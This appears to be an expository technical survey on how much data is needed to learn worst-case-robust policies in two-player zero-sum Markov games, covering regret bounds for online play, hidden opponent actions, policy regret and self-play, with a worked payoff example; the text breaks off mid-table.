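# Learning a worst-case-robust policy in two-player Markov games: how much data online exploration and fixed datasets need

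## The goal and the three ways to get data

A two-player zero-sum Markov game is a mathematical model of two players who compete over a series of steps, in a setting that changes in response to both players' actions. Whatever one player gains, the other loses. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 as stochastic games, a name many papers still use. With only one player, the model becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards.

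In a two-player game, a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) can earn a great deal against one opponent and very little against another. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, points out that many of the celebrated game-playing systems outside poker were tested against fixed agents or human players, sometimes over a handful of matches, although a real opponent can study a policy for weaknesses. The theory of learning in Markov games has a harder goal, which is to find a policy that does as well as possible against the opponent that best exploits it. Because data takes time and money to collect, the practical question is how much play a learner must see before it can commit to such a policy.

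### The game and its three forms

Most of the theory uses the episodic form defined by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*. The game has S states, and each episode lasts H steps and starts from the same state. At every step both players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously, the learner from A actions and the opponent from B. Each then sees what the other did. The learner receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is also the opponent's loss, so the learner's total reward over an episode is between 0 and H. The game then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the step, the current state and the two actions. Turn-based games such as Go also fit this form. As Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) note in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, the waiting player has only one action, which does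 nothing.

In the discounted form, play never ends, and a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so this quantity plays the same role as the episode length H. In the average-reward form, play also never ends, and the score is the long-run average reward per step. Wei and colleagues prefer this form for games that call for long-term planning, because discounting gives weight to only a limited stretch of the future. But without a fresh start every H steps, an opponent might steer the learner into a bad state and keep it there, and a learner who does not yet know the game cannot foresee this. Wei and colleagues therefore have to assume that, whatever the opponent does, the learner can always reach any state in at most D steps on average, for some finite D.

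If the learner knows the game completely, it needs no data. Shapley's method works backwards from the end. At the last step, each state is a table of rewards with A rows and B columns, and a small linear program finds the best way to play the table and its value. One step earlier, the learner adds the expected value of the next state to each reward and solves the new tables. After H rounds, it has a best policy for every step and state. In practice, the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. Most papers assume the rewards are known because, as Liu and colleagues remark, learning the transitions is harder. The statistical problem is therefore to determine how accurately the learner must know those probabilities and how it can learn them.

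### What makes a policy robust

Write μ for the learner's policy, ν for the opponent's, and V(μ, ν) for the learner's expected reward over an episode when the two meet. The best response to μ is the opponent policy that makes V(μ, ν) as small as possible, and the reward the learner then expects is the worst-case value of μ. The highest worst-case value that any learner policy can reach is the game value, V*. In symbols:

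worst-case value of μ = min over ν of V(μ, ν)

V* = max over μ of min over ν of V(μ, ν)

exploitability of μ = V* − worst-case value of μ

A policy is robust to within a tolerance ε if its exploitability is at most ε. Papers also call this a maximin policy, after the formula.

Swapping "max" and "min" in this formula does not change V*. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same whether the opponent sees the learner's policy before answering or has to commit first. Von Neumann proved this for a single table of rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that the version for Markov games is a different theorem, because over several steps V(μ, ν) no longer depends on the two policies in the simple way that it does in a single table.

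The theorem holds only if players may randomise. Suppose the learner and the opponent each choose one of two actions, and the learner gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. A learner who always picks the same action gets 0 against a best response. A learner who tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 on average whatever the opponent does, because even an opponent who knows about the coin cannot know how it lands. Randomising is unnecessary once the other player's policy is fixed. The remaining player then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes, and Ding recalls that every finite Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. So the opponent can always answer with a deterministic best response, while the learner may have to randomise.

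It does not always have to. Take a game that lasts one step, with two actions on each side and these rewards for the learner:

| | Opponent plays b1 | Opponent plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Learner plays a2 | 0 | 0.75 |

The opponent's best response to every learner policy is b1, because it gives the learner less than b2 does in both rows (0.25 instead of 0.5 for a1, and 0 instead of 0.75 for a2). A learner who plays a1 with probability p and a2 otherwise therefore has a worst-case value of 0.25p. This is largest at p = 1, so a1 is the robust choice and the game value is 0.25. Although a2 has the largest payoff in the table, it is the better choice only against an opponent who plays b2 more than half the time. Always playing a2 has an exploitability of 0.25, and playing each action with probability 0.5 has an exploitability of 0.125.

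The pair (a1, b1) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing policy alone. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, V*, and the learner's policy in any of them is robust.

Much of the literature scores a pair of policies (μ, ν), instead of one policy, by its duality gap. This is the most that any learner policy could get against ν, minus the least that μ could get against any opponent. The gap is the sum of the opponent's exploitability, which is the first quantity minus V*, and the learner's, which is V* minus the second. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) state in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* that the worst-case value of μ never exceeds V* and the best reply to ν never earns less than V*, a property called weak duality. Neither exploitability can therefore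 be negative, so a small duality gap guarantees that the learner's policy is robust.

The reverse does not hold. The pair (a1, b2) has a duality gap of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, but a1 is perfectly robust and the whole gap comes from the opponent's bad choice. A small duality gap therefore requires accuracy on the opponent's side too, which is unnecessary for someone who wants only the learner's policy. Conventions also differ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger of the two players' gains from deviating, while Liu and colleagues in effect use the sum, so the two measures can differ by a factor of two for the same starting state.

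Beating one particular opponent is also a different task from finding a robust policy, and it can be harder. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) shows that approximate equilibria can be learned efficiently. But it also shows that learning a best response to a fixed opponent whose actions may depend on the full history is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

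### Where the data come from

Each record of play contains the step, the state, both players' actions, the reward and the next state. The ways to get these records differ in who chose the actions.

When the learner plays a live opponent, it controls only its own actions. The opponent may be weak or strong, may adapt, and may never visit large parts of the game. If the opponent in the small game above never plays b1, the learner never sees the column that determines which action is robust.

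In self-play, the learner controls both sides. Bai and colleagues describe this as an algorithm learning by playing against itself without direct supervision. The learner can try any pair of actions in any state it reaches, but it must reach that state by playing from the start of an episode. A simulator, also called a generative model, removes this constraint by returning a sampled next state for any state and pair of actions the learner chooses.

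With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot collect more data, and it did not choose, and may not know, the policies that generated the data it has. Whether it can learn a robust policy then depends on which situations the dataset covers. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that good coverage of the equilibrium policies alone is not enough.

The word "offline" has been used for two of these ways to get data. Wei and colleagues (2017) and Xie and colleagues (2020) used it for training in which the learner controls both players, and "online" for play against an arbitrary opponent. Cui and Du use "offline" for learning from a fixed dataset, as single-agent research does, and that sense has since become the usual one. Chen and colleagues define the word this way, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses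 it this way in its title. Training that controls both players is now called self-play and counts as online, since the learner generates new play. An "offline sample complexity" in the paper by Wei and colleagues is therefore a result about self-play. Reading it as a result about recorded data would greatly overstate what such data can achieve, because the paper's algorithm decides at each point what to try next.

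### Regret, sample complexity, and the step between them

Regret is the total a learner loses while it is still learning. In Markov games, the term refers to two different quantities.

Regret against the opponent compares the learner's reward with the game value V*, which is what a robust policy could guarantee. In the average-reward setting, Wei and colleagues define it as the sum over steps of V* minus the reward received, where V* is an average per step. In the episodic setting, it is the sum over episodes of V* minus the episode's reward. An opponent who plays badly may let the learner earn more than V*, so this regret can be negative, and it can stay low even when a stronger opponent could exploit the learner's policy.

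Regret against best responses is the sum, over episodes, of the duality gap of the two policies played. The gap is the difference between the value a best-responding learner would get against the opponent's policy and the value the learner's policy would get against a best-responding opponent, so it doesn't depend on how the episode turned out. In the small game, a learner who plays a2 against b2 has a regret of −0.5 per round by the first measure and +0.75 by this one.

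Sample complexity is the amount of data that guarantees an error of at most ε with high probability. Papers count data in different units, so readers need to convert them to compare results. Liu and colleagues count episodes. Others count single steps, which multiplies the number by H. Papers on fixed datasets count recorded transitions. Wei and colleagues count the steps at which the current policy falls short of the game value by more than ε. If that count cannot exceed L, a run longer than L steps must contain at least one policy that falls short by at most ε, although finding out which one takes further work.

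A short argument converts a bound on regret against best responses into a sample complexity bound. Suppose the learner has played K episodes with policies μ1, μ2, …, μK, and the average duality gap over those episodes was g. The learner keeps all K policies and, before each future episode, draws one at random and plays it to the end. This random mixture counts as a single policy because Bai and colleagues let a policy use a random number shared across all steps of an episode.

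The regret is measured against an opponent who plays a best response to each of the K policies. An opponent facing the lottery may know all K policies but not which one was drawn, so it must choose a single strategy against the mixture. It may guess the draw from the learner's first moves, but it can never do better than an opponent who knew the draw from the start. So the worst-case value of the lottery is at least the average of the K worst-case values. Its exploitability is therefore at most the average exploitability of the K policies, which is at most g.

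The last step is to make g small. A typical algorithm has regret of at most C√K after K episodes, where C depends on the size of the game. Then g is at most C/√K, so K = C²/ε² episodes are enough to bring it down to ε. This is the source of the 1/ε² in nearly every bound in this field, and it means that halving the error takes four times the data. If regret grows in proportion to K, g does not shrink and the argument gives no useful bound.

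Sometimes the learner wants to draw a single policy and keep it. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for one player using Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The drawn policy therefore has an error of at most g/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof sets δ to one over the logarithm of the problem size, so the extra factor 1/δ is only logarithmic. A single-player regret of about √(SAH³K) then gives a sample complexity of about SAH³/ε² episodes.

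Suppose that in the small game, over 100 episodes, the opponent's side always plays b1, while the learner's side plays a2 ten times and a1 ninety times. Each use of a2 adds 0.25 to the regret, for a total of 2.5, or 0.025 per episode. The lottery plays a1 with probability 0.9, so its worst-case value is 0.225 and its exploitability is exactly 0.025. Drawing one policy and keeping it gives the same exploitability on average, but there is a 10% chance that the policy is a2, which has an exploitability of 0.25.

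Regret against a live opponent does not allow that step. It uses the right benchmark, but it counts rewards earned against the opponent the learner happened to meet, and those rewards don't limit how badly the learner could do against a better one. Liu and colleagues point out that R-max, an early algorithm for Markov games published in 2002 by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, has only this kind of guarantee, which implies no sample complexity for finding equilibrium policies.

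### One interval, two uses

Nearly every algorithm in this field, whatever its source of data, starts by counting how often each combination of state and actions occurs and calculating how far off an estimate from that many samples could be.

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard way to bound the error in an average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean. At δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.14 after 100 samples and 0.07 after 400. An algorithm needs many such intervals to hold at once, so it divides δ among them, which increases the margin only through the logarithm.

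The same approach works for the transition probabilities. The learner estimates the probability of moving to a given next state as the fraction of times that move happened. Wei and colleagues then take the set of all games whose transition probabilities are close to these fractions, with the allowed distance shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, and show that this set contains the true game with high probability. Most later work skips this set and puts the interval directly around an action's expected future reward. The interval's width also shrinks as 1/√n, but it grows with the largest total reward the learner could still collect, which is one reason long episodes need so much data.

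The learner has to decide whether to plan with the upper or lower end of each interval. In the small game, each entry in the table is now the mean of noisy rewards between 0 and 1. The learner has seen (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b2) 400 times each, and the average rewards happen to equal the true means. It has never seen (a2, b1), so it knows only that this entry lies between 0 and 1.

Optimism means planning with the end of the interval that is best for the planner. The learner uses the upper ends, so the missing entry becomes 1 and a2 now looks better than a1 against either reply. In self-play the opponent is optimistic too. It wants low rewards, so it plans with the lower ends, which are 0 for the missing entry and about 0.18 for (a1, b1), and b1 looks better against either row. Together they play (a2, b1), the combination with no data. The learner finds that its reward is 0, the upper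 end falls, and soon a1 looks best again. Xie and colleagues build their exploration on this pairing of upper and lower bounds.

Pessimism means planning with the end of the range that is worst for the planner. With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot collect more data, so it treats the missing entry as 0. The worst case is then 0 for a2 and about 0.18 for a1, so the learner keeps a1. If it had planned optimistically, it would have settled on a2 permanently because of a payoff that was never observed.

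The one-player case shows why optimism suits online exploration and pessimism suits a fixed dataset. Suppose each action's true mean lies within a margin w of its observed average, where w varies by action. An optimistic learner picks the action with the highest upper end (average plus w), which is at least the best action's true mean. The chosen action's own mean is at most 2w below that upper end, so the learner loses at most 2w, where w is the chosen action's margin. If the loss is large, w must be large too, and playing the action shrinks it. A pessimistic learner picks the action with the highest lower end (average minus w), and by similar reasoning it loses at most 2w, where w is the best action's margin. It cannot shrink any margin by playing, but it needs only the best action's margin to be small, so the other actions can have hardly any data.

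If a learner doesn't subtract a margin for uncertainty from each average, a rarely observed action can mislead it, and more data on other actions won't fix the error. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, where each observation has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The dataset contains the good action N − 1 times and the bad one once. The good action's observed average is below 1 half the time, and the bad action's single observation is at least 1 with probability at least 0.15. These events are independent, so a learner that compares raw averages picks the bad action at least 7.5% of the time, however large N is. Subtracting the margin, which is wide for an action observed once, rules out the bad action with high probability.

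## Playing against an opponent you do not control

A learner facing a live opponent chooses only its own actions, so it cannot decide which action pairs it observes. It can still try to keep its regret low, which means earning nearly as much as a robust policy would have guaranteed. Wei and colleagues showed in 2017 how to do this in average-reward games, where play runs for T steps without resets. Their algorithm, Upper Confidence Stochastic Game (UCSG), requires the learner to see the opponent's action after every step.

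### What UCSG does in each phase

UCSG extends UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm for one-player problems. The learner changes its policy only at the start of a phase, after three calculations.

In the first two, it updates its transition counts and the set of plausible games that the previous section described.

A game belongs to the set if, for every state and pair of actions, the absolute differences between its transition probabilities and the estimates sum to at most √(2S ln(1/δ₁)/n). Here n is the number of observations of that combination and δ₁ is a small failure probability, δ/(2S²AB log₂T). A further condition limits the error for each next state separately, more tightly for next states that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. With 10 states, 25 pairs of actions, a million steps and δ = 0.05, the limit on the total difference is about 0.54 after 1,000 observations and 0.054 after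 100,000. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so after 1,000 observations the set can still include games that differ considerably from the estimates.

Finally, the learner picks the game in the set with the highest game value, together with a maximin policy for it. The learner is optimistic about the unknown transition probabilities but still plans for the worst possible opponent. Because searching through every plausible game one by one is impractical, Wei and colleagues define a larger game in which each of the learner's actions also includes a choice of transition probabilities from the plausible set. Solving this larger game by value iteration gives the highest-value game and its policy together, to within 1/√t at step t.

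The learner plays this policy until the total count for some combination of state and actions has doubled since the phase began. Each count can double only about log₂T times, so the run has at most roughly SAB log₂T phases. In the example above, that limit is 5,000 policy changes in a million steps. Limiting the changes matters because play needs time to settle into its long-run pattern after each one.

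### Two reachability assumptions and what they buy

Wei and colleagues need an assumption that prevents the opponent from trapping the learner. It has two forms, both about stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. The weaker form, from the previous section, is that against any opponent policy the learner can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The stronger form is that every pair of policies leads from any state to any other within the same average time, even if neither player is trying to get there. In both cases D is the diameter of the game.

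The small game from the previous section shows the difference between the two assumptions. Suppose each number in its table is the probability of moving from a start state to a "win" state that pays 1 rather than a "lose" state that pays 0, and both states lead back to the start. If the learner always plays a2 and the opponent always plays b1, play never reaches the win state, so the stronger assumption fails. The weaker assumption holds because the opponent who makes the win state hardest to reach always plays b1, and a1 still reaches it with probability 1/4 against that opponent. Getting from the lose state to the win state then takes eight steps on average, and no other trip between states takes longer, so D = 8.

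Leaving out logarithms and constants, the regret bounds are:

stronger assumption: D³S⁵AB + DS√(ABT)

weaker assumption: (DS²AB·T²)^(1/3)

Both bounds shrink towards zero when divided by T, so in the long run the learner earns at least the game value per step. The square-root bound grows more slowly with T, but it has a large constant term, D³S⁵AB, which is 2.5 billion when D = 10, S = 10 and AB = 25. Regret cannot exceed T, so this bound is uninformative for runs shorter than 2.5 billion steps. The cube-root bound also holds under the stronger assumption, which implies the weaker one, and with these numbers it is the smaller of the two until T reaches about a trillion steps.

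UCSG was still a large improvement on R-max, the 2002 algorithm with the same kind of guarantee. By Wei and colleagues' conversion, R-max needs about D³S²AB/ε⁶ steps to bring average regret down to ε, while UCSG needs about DS²AB/ε³. At D = 10 and ε = 0.1, the R-max figure is 100,000 times larger. R-max also requires ε and a measure of how quickly the game mixes to be given as inputs.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(DSAT). Wei and colleagues take this lower bound from one-player problems, which are games where the opponent has a single action. In the bound, A therefore counts only the learner's actions, although Wei and colleagues use the same letter for the number of action pairs. The bound does not settle whether regret must grow with B, the number of opponent actions.

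### Where the regret comes from

The proof for the stronger assumption must handle an opponent who may change its behaviour at every step in response to everything that has happened. Such an opponent has no fixed long-run average reward to compare between games. Wei and colleagues therefore replace it, in the proof only, with an imaginary stationary opponent. In each state, this opponent plays each action with the average probability that the real opponent gave it over the visits to that state during the phase. If the real opponent played b1 on the first five visits and b2 on the next five, the imaginary one plays each with probability one half. The learner never needs this opponent, which can be constructed only after the phase ends. The average does not exist for a state that play did not visit during the phase, but Wei and colleagues show that phases with unvisited states take up only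 about DS²AB steps in total.

Let r be the average reward per step that the learner receives in a phase. The regret per step then splits into four parts:

V* − r = (V* − P) + (P − Q) + (Q − R) + (R − r)

P is the worst-case value of the learner's policy in the favourable game the learner picked. Q is the policy's average reward against the imaginary opponent in that game, and R is its average reward against the same opponent in the true game.

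Optimism bounds V* − P. With high probability the true game is in the plausible set, so the most favourable game in that set is worth at least as much as the true one, and P can fall below V* only by the planning tolerance. This adds up to about √T over the whole run. P − Q is never positive, because no opponent can push the learner below its worst case. R − r comes from chance and from the loss while play settles after each policy change, and totals about D√(ST) + DSAB.

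The main term to bound is Q − R, the effect of playing the same two policies in two games with slightly different transition probabilities. A small error in those probabilities matters more when some states are much worse to be in than others. In a one-player problem, the disadvantage of a bad state is at most D, because the learner could travel to the good state in D steps and then carry on as before. This argument fails in a two-player game because it requires the opponent to play a best response in the favourable game, which the real opponent may not do. Wei and colleagues instead show that once the estimates are accurate enough, travel times in the favourable game are at most twice those in the true game, which limits the disadvantage to 2D. This gives the term DS√(ABT). Phases in which the estimates are not accurate enough contribute the large constant D³S⁵AB.

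Under the weaker assumption, two arbitrary policies may never connect some states, so travel times have no such limit. Wei and colleagues divide the run into blocks of h steps, again only in the proof, and treat each block as a separate short game. Dividing the run adds about TD/h to the regret, and estimation errors add about S√(hABT). Longer blocks shrink the first term and increase the second, and choosing h to balance them gives the cube root in the bound.

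### Low regret without a robust policy

Suppose the opponent in the small game always plays b2. A learner running UCSG never sees what happens after b1, so its set of plausible games always includes one in which b1 leads to the win state for certain. It picks a favourable game of this kind, in which b2 is the opponent's better reply, and so chooses the action that does best against b2. Once it has tried a1 often enough to see that a1 wins only half the time, it settles on a2.

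It then earns 0.75 per round on average, and its total regret keeps falling by 0.5 per round. But a2 has a worst-case value of 0, the lowest possible. More rounds against the same opponent would not help, because they would give no data on the column that makes a1 the robust choice.

This does not contradict the theorem. If the opponent switches to b1, the learner loses 0.25 per round relative to the game value, but it also collects the missing data and soon moves back to a1. The regret bound covers that adjustment. The bound applies only while the learner keeps learning, so it gives no guarantee to someone who copies the current policy after a million rounds and uses it against a different opponent.

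### Short episodes and hidden actions

When play restarts every H steps, an opponent can trap the learner only until the end of the episode, so the reachability assumptions are unnecessary. Xie and colleagues proved a regret bound of √(d³H³T) for this setting, where T is the total number of steps. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The tabular case is the special case d = SAB. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step, estimates future reward by least squares and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then solves the matrix game these estimates define in each state and plays its own side of the solution. It needs only upper confidence bounds, because it does not choose the opponent's actions.

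All of this relies on seeing the opponent's actions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied a learner that sees only the states, its own actions and its rewards. This learner can never work out the transition probabilities, however long it plays, because it cannot tell which opponent action led to which result. Their algorithm, V-ol, works without them. For each state, it keeps one estimate of future reward and a set of weights on the learner's actions. It raises or lowers the weights according to how well each action has done, measured by the reward plus the estimated future reward from the next state.

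Tian and colleagues adapted this approach from a self-play algorithm by Bai and colleagues, but with the original settings the regret bound grows in proportion to K, the number of episodes. The self-play proof relies on both sides running matching algorithms. Against an arbitrary opponent, old observations can be misleading, so Tian and colleagues give more weight to recent ones through a parameter G. Their regret bound is about √(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G. A larger G shrinks the second term but makes the estimates noisier, which increases the first. For large K, the best choice of G gives a bound of about H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3). This bound does not depend on B, the number of opponent actions. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so an algorithm whose regret grew with B would be impractical against them.

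For six years nobody knew whether K^(2/3) regret was unavoidable for a learner that cannot see the opponent's actions. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) proves a regret bound equal to the smaller of √K + (CK)^(1/3) and √(LK), where L counts how often the opponent switches policy and C measures how much its policies vary. This is √K for a fixed opponent and still K^(2/3) in the worst case. The paper also raises the benchmark from the game value to the empirical Nash value, which is the value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only the policies it actually played there. Against an opponent who always plays b2, the empirical Nash value of the small game is 0.75, so a learner with low regret against this benchmark has to find a2.

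*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) closed the gap. It first explains why methods like V-ol get stuck. Suppose the learner plays a million rounds and reaches the same state in the second step of each one. It loses nothing there for the first 990,000 rounds and 1 per round for the last 10,000. The running average of its losses there never rises above 0.01, so the estimates passed back to the first step add up to at most 100 over those last rounds, while the real losses add up to 10,000. Forgetting old data faster reduces this lag, but the learner must then relearn its choices more often. If it remembers about W rounds, the lag adds roughly W to the regret and the relearning adds roughly K/√W, which balance at K^(2/3).

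Their new algorithm avoids the lag by evaluating whole sets of predictions. The learner keeps a long list of candidate tables, each with a predicted future loss for every state and its own policy. Weights shared across all states record how credible each table is. In each state, the learner mixes the candidates' policies so that the predictions stay consistent from one step to the next whatever the hidden opponent does. The regret is at most about H^(3/2)S√(AK), where S counts the states of all steps together, and this bound holds for the stronger empirical benchmark. The algorithm needs a lot of computation because the list can have up to about 10⁴⁰ tables with 10 states, 10 steps and 1,000 episodes. Nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm with the same rate, and the best lower bound, H√(SAK), is smaller by a factor of √(HS).

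The table below puts these episodic results on one scale. S is the number of states at each step, so the November bound becomes √(H⁵S²AK). The last column gives the number of episodes that brings average regret per episode down to 0.1 when H = S = 10 and A = B = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Learner sees opponent's actions | Regret against V* | Episodes for average regret 0.1 |
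|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2020 | yes | √(H⁴S³A³B³K) | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Tian and colleagues, Q-ol | yes | √(H⁵SABK) | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Tian and colleagues, V-ol | no | H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3) | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | no | √(H⁵S²AK) | 5 × 10⁹ |

Tian and colleagues analysed the algorithm Q-ol for comparison. It keeps an estimate for every pair of actions, so its bound contains B. When B exceeds S, the November bound is smaller, even though the learner sees less.

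A 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy also reached √K, but Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that its benchmark is lower. The opponent in Appel and Kosoy's game responds after seeing the learner's action. In the matching game from the previous section, a fair coin guarantees 0.5, but this opponent would keep the learner at 0, so any learner would meet the benchmark.

### Competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight

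A learner can earn more than the game value against a weak opponent, but Xie and colleagues left open how to do so. The usual stronger aim is to match the best single policy the learner could have chosen had it known all the opponent's policies in advance. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of K games and paper for the second half. Always playing paper wins K/2 games and draws the rest, while the equilibrium policy wins as often as it loses on average.

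Low regret in hindsight can conflict with robustness. Against an opponent who always plays b2, the best fixed policy in the small game is a2. The robust action a1 does 0.25 worse every round, so an algorithm with low regret cannot keep playing a1.

It is also far harder to achieve. When the learner cannot see the opponent's actions, Tian and colleagues prove that its regret is at least on the order of the smaller of √(2^H·K) and K. Their example works like a combination lock with H binary digits. The combination stays the same, but the opponent randomly scrambles the transitions in each episode, so the states the learner visits don't reveal whether its moves were right. Only the reward at the end provides that information, and a good reward requires every digit to be correct. With H = 30, the learner must search among about a billion combinations.

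*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a single learner facing transition probabilities that an adversary fixes in advance and changes from one episode to the next. A game with a hidden opponent looks the same to the learner. The best policy may have to remember the whole episode, because an early state can reveal which transitions are in force. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds, which put the best achievable regret over K episodes at about √((SA)^H·K). Regret can therefore grow more slowly than K, but with S = 10 states, A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps per episode, the bound only falls below K after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

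Learning can be hard even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that, even in a game of constant size, regret against the best fixed policy can be at least proportional to K until K reaches about 2^H if the opponent uses one fixed policy with memory. An opponent who remembers the episode can choose actions that determine the next state, and so can simulate any problem in which part of the state is hidden from the learner. Such problems can require exponentially many samples. Learning can be nearly as hard against an opponent without memory who draws one of just H policies at random for each episode. An opponent with a single fixed policy and no memory does not cause this difficulty, because the learner then faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

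If the opponent instead reveals its whole policy after each episode, the learner can use its estimate of the game to calculate how every alternative policy would have done. In the algorithm of Liu, Wang and Jin, the learner assigns a weight to each candidate policy, raises the weights of those with high optimistic value estimates, and draws its next policy at random according to the weights. Its regret against the best policy without memory is about √(H⁴S²ABK), whatever the opponent does. It can also have low regret against policies that use memory, provided the opponent uses only a few different policies.

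If both sides have too many policies, the number of episodes needed is again exponential in H. Liu, Wang and Jin prove this with a single-state game with two actions per player, in which the learner scores only by matching the opponent's last action. In each episode the opponent plays a sequence drawn at random from all 2^H fixed sequences of actions, so any learner matches the last action half the time. But as long as the number of episodes is well below 2^H, there is a policy that uses the earlier actions in each sequence to match the last one, and the learner could not have known that policy in advance.

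Computation is a separate obstacle. Bai and colleagues proved that learning a best response can be as hard as learning parity with noise. In the parity problem, the learner sees random strings of bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd, and must find those positions even though some labels are wrong. They conclude that if this problem is as hard as computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can keep regret low against arbitrary opponents in this stronger sense. This would also rule out finding an equilibrium efficiently by running such an algorithm separately for each player. Liu, Wang and Jin later proved a hardness result that holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent chooses from about H known policies and reveals its choice after every episode.

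### Opponents who react to the learner

Another weakness of the hindsight benchmark is that it assumes the opponent would have played the same policies whatever the learner did. Suppose the opponent in the small game plays b2 whenever the learner's policy is a1 and b1 whenever it is a2. A learner who always plays a1 earns 0.5 per round. In hindsight, a2 would have earned 0.75 against the same b2, so the learner's regret is 0.25 per round. But if the learner had played a2, the opponent would have played b1 and the learner would have earned nothing.

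*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) therefore uses policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what the best fixed policy would have earned if the learner had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. In the example, the learner who always plays a1 has no policy regret.

Without limits on the opponent, the learner cannot achieve this goal. An opponent who never forgets can punish the learner forever for the policy it used in the first episode, and policy regret then grows in proportion to K. It is still not enough to require that the opponent react only to the learner's current policy and always react to it in the same way. Its reactions to two similar policies may be unrelated, so the learner may have to try nearly every policy it has. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.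 Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain a workable bound by also requiring consistency, meaning that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. Under these three conditions, policy regret is at most about H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BK).

An opponent who plays a best response to the learner's current policy in every episode is especially useful for learning a robust policy. The learner's expected reward in each episode is then its worst-case value, and its regret is the sum of the exploitabilities of the policies it has played. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that policy regret against this opponent is the same sum, and that Q-ol keeps it to about √K because its guarantee against the game value holds for every opponent. Drawing one of the learner's past policies at random for each new episode then gives a robust policy, by the same argument as in self-play. However, either the opponent must know the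 game well enough to find best responses, or the learner must control the opponent's side too, as in the self-play version of UCSG.

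## Controlling both players and choosing which policy to keep

A learner that also controls the opponent can choose which replies to test, so it does not have to wait for a strong opponent to expose the flaws in its policy. Wei and colleagues use this control in a second version of UCSG, which aims to find one robust policy rather than keep regret low. A long run can have thousands of phases, each with its own policy, and some of those policies may be bad, so the algorithm must use its own data to choose which one to keep.

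### An optimistic learner and an opponent that replies

In each phase, the learner plans optimistically, as it does against a live opponent. The opponent, knowing the learner's policy, then chooses its own policy and a game from the set of plausible games that together give the learner the lowest average reward. Because the learner's policy is fixed, this is a one-player problem, and value iteration solves it in the same way as the learner's planning problem. Both players keep their policies until the phase ends.

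The search is optimistic for the opponent and therefore pessimistic for the learner, so it gives a low estimate of the worst-case value of the learner's policy. Playing the opponent's policy then collects data on the situations where the learner's policy might do badly. If the learner's policy does badly there, the learner moves on to another one, and if it does well, the estimate rises.

The opponent only needs a good reply to one policy, so its own policy may be easy to beat. Getting a robust policy for the opponent requires running the algorithm again with the roles swapped. Wei and colleagues argue that working on one player's policy at a time saves data, and they present their method as an extension of *Maximin Action Identification* (2016). That paper treats a simpler game, in which the learner picks an action and the opponent sees it before replying. To reject an action, the learner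 only needs good data on one reply that does well against it.

The small game from the first section shows the saving. Suppose again that the learner has 400 observations of every combination except (a2, b1), which it has never tried, and that all observed averages match the true means. In the table below, the optimistic value is the worst-case value of the learner's policy when every entry is at the upper end of its 95% interval, and the pessimistic value is the same quantity at the lower ends.

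| Phase | Observations of (a2, b1) | Learner's policy | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a2 | 0.818 | 0 | 0.818 |
| 4 | 4 | a2 | 0.679 | 0 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 8 | a2 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.480 |
| 6 | 16 | a2 | 0.340 | 0 | 0.340 |
| 7 | 32 | a1 | 0.318 | 0.182 | 0.136 |
| 9 | 32 | a1 | 0.284 | 0.216 | 0.068 |

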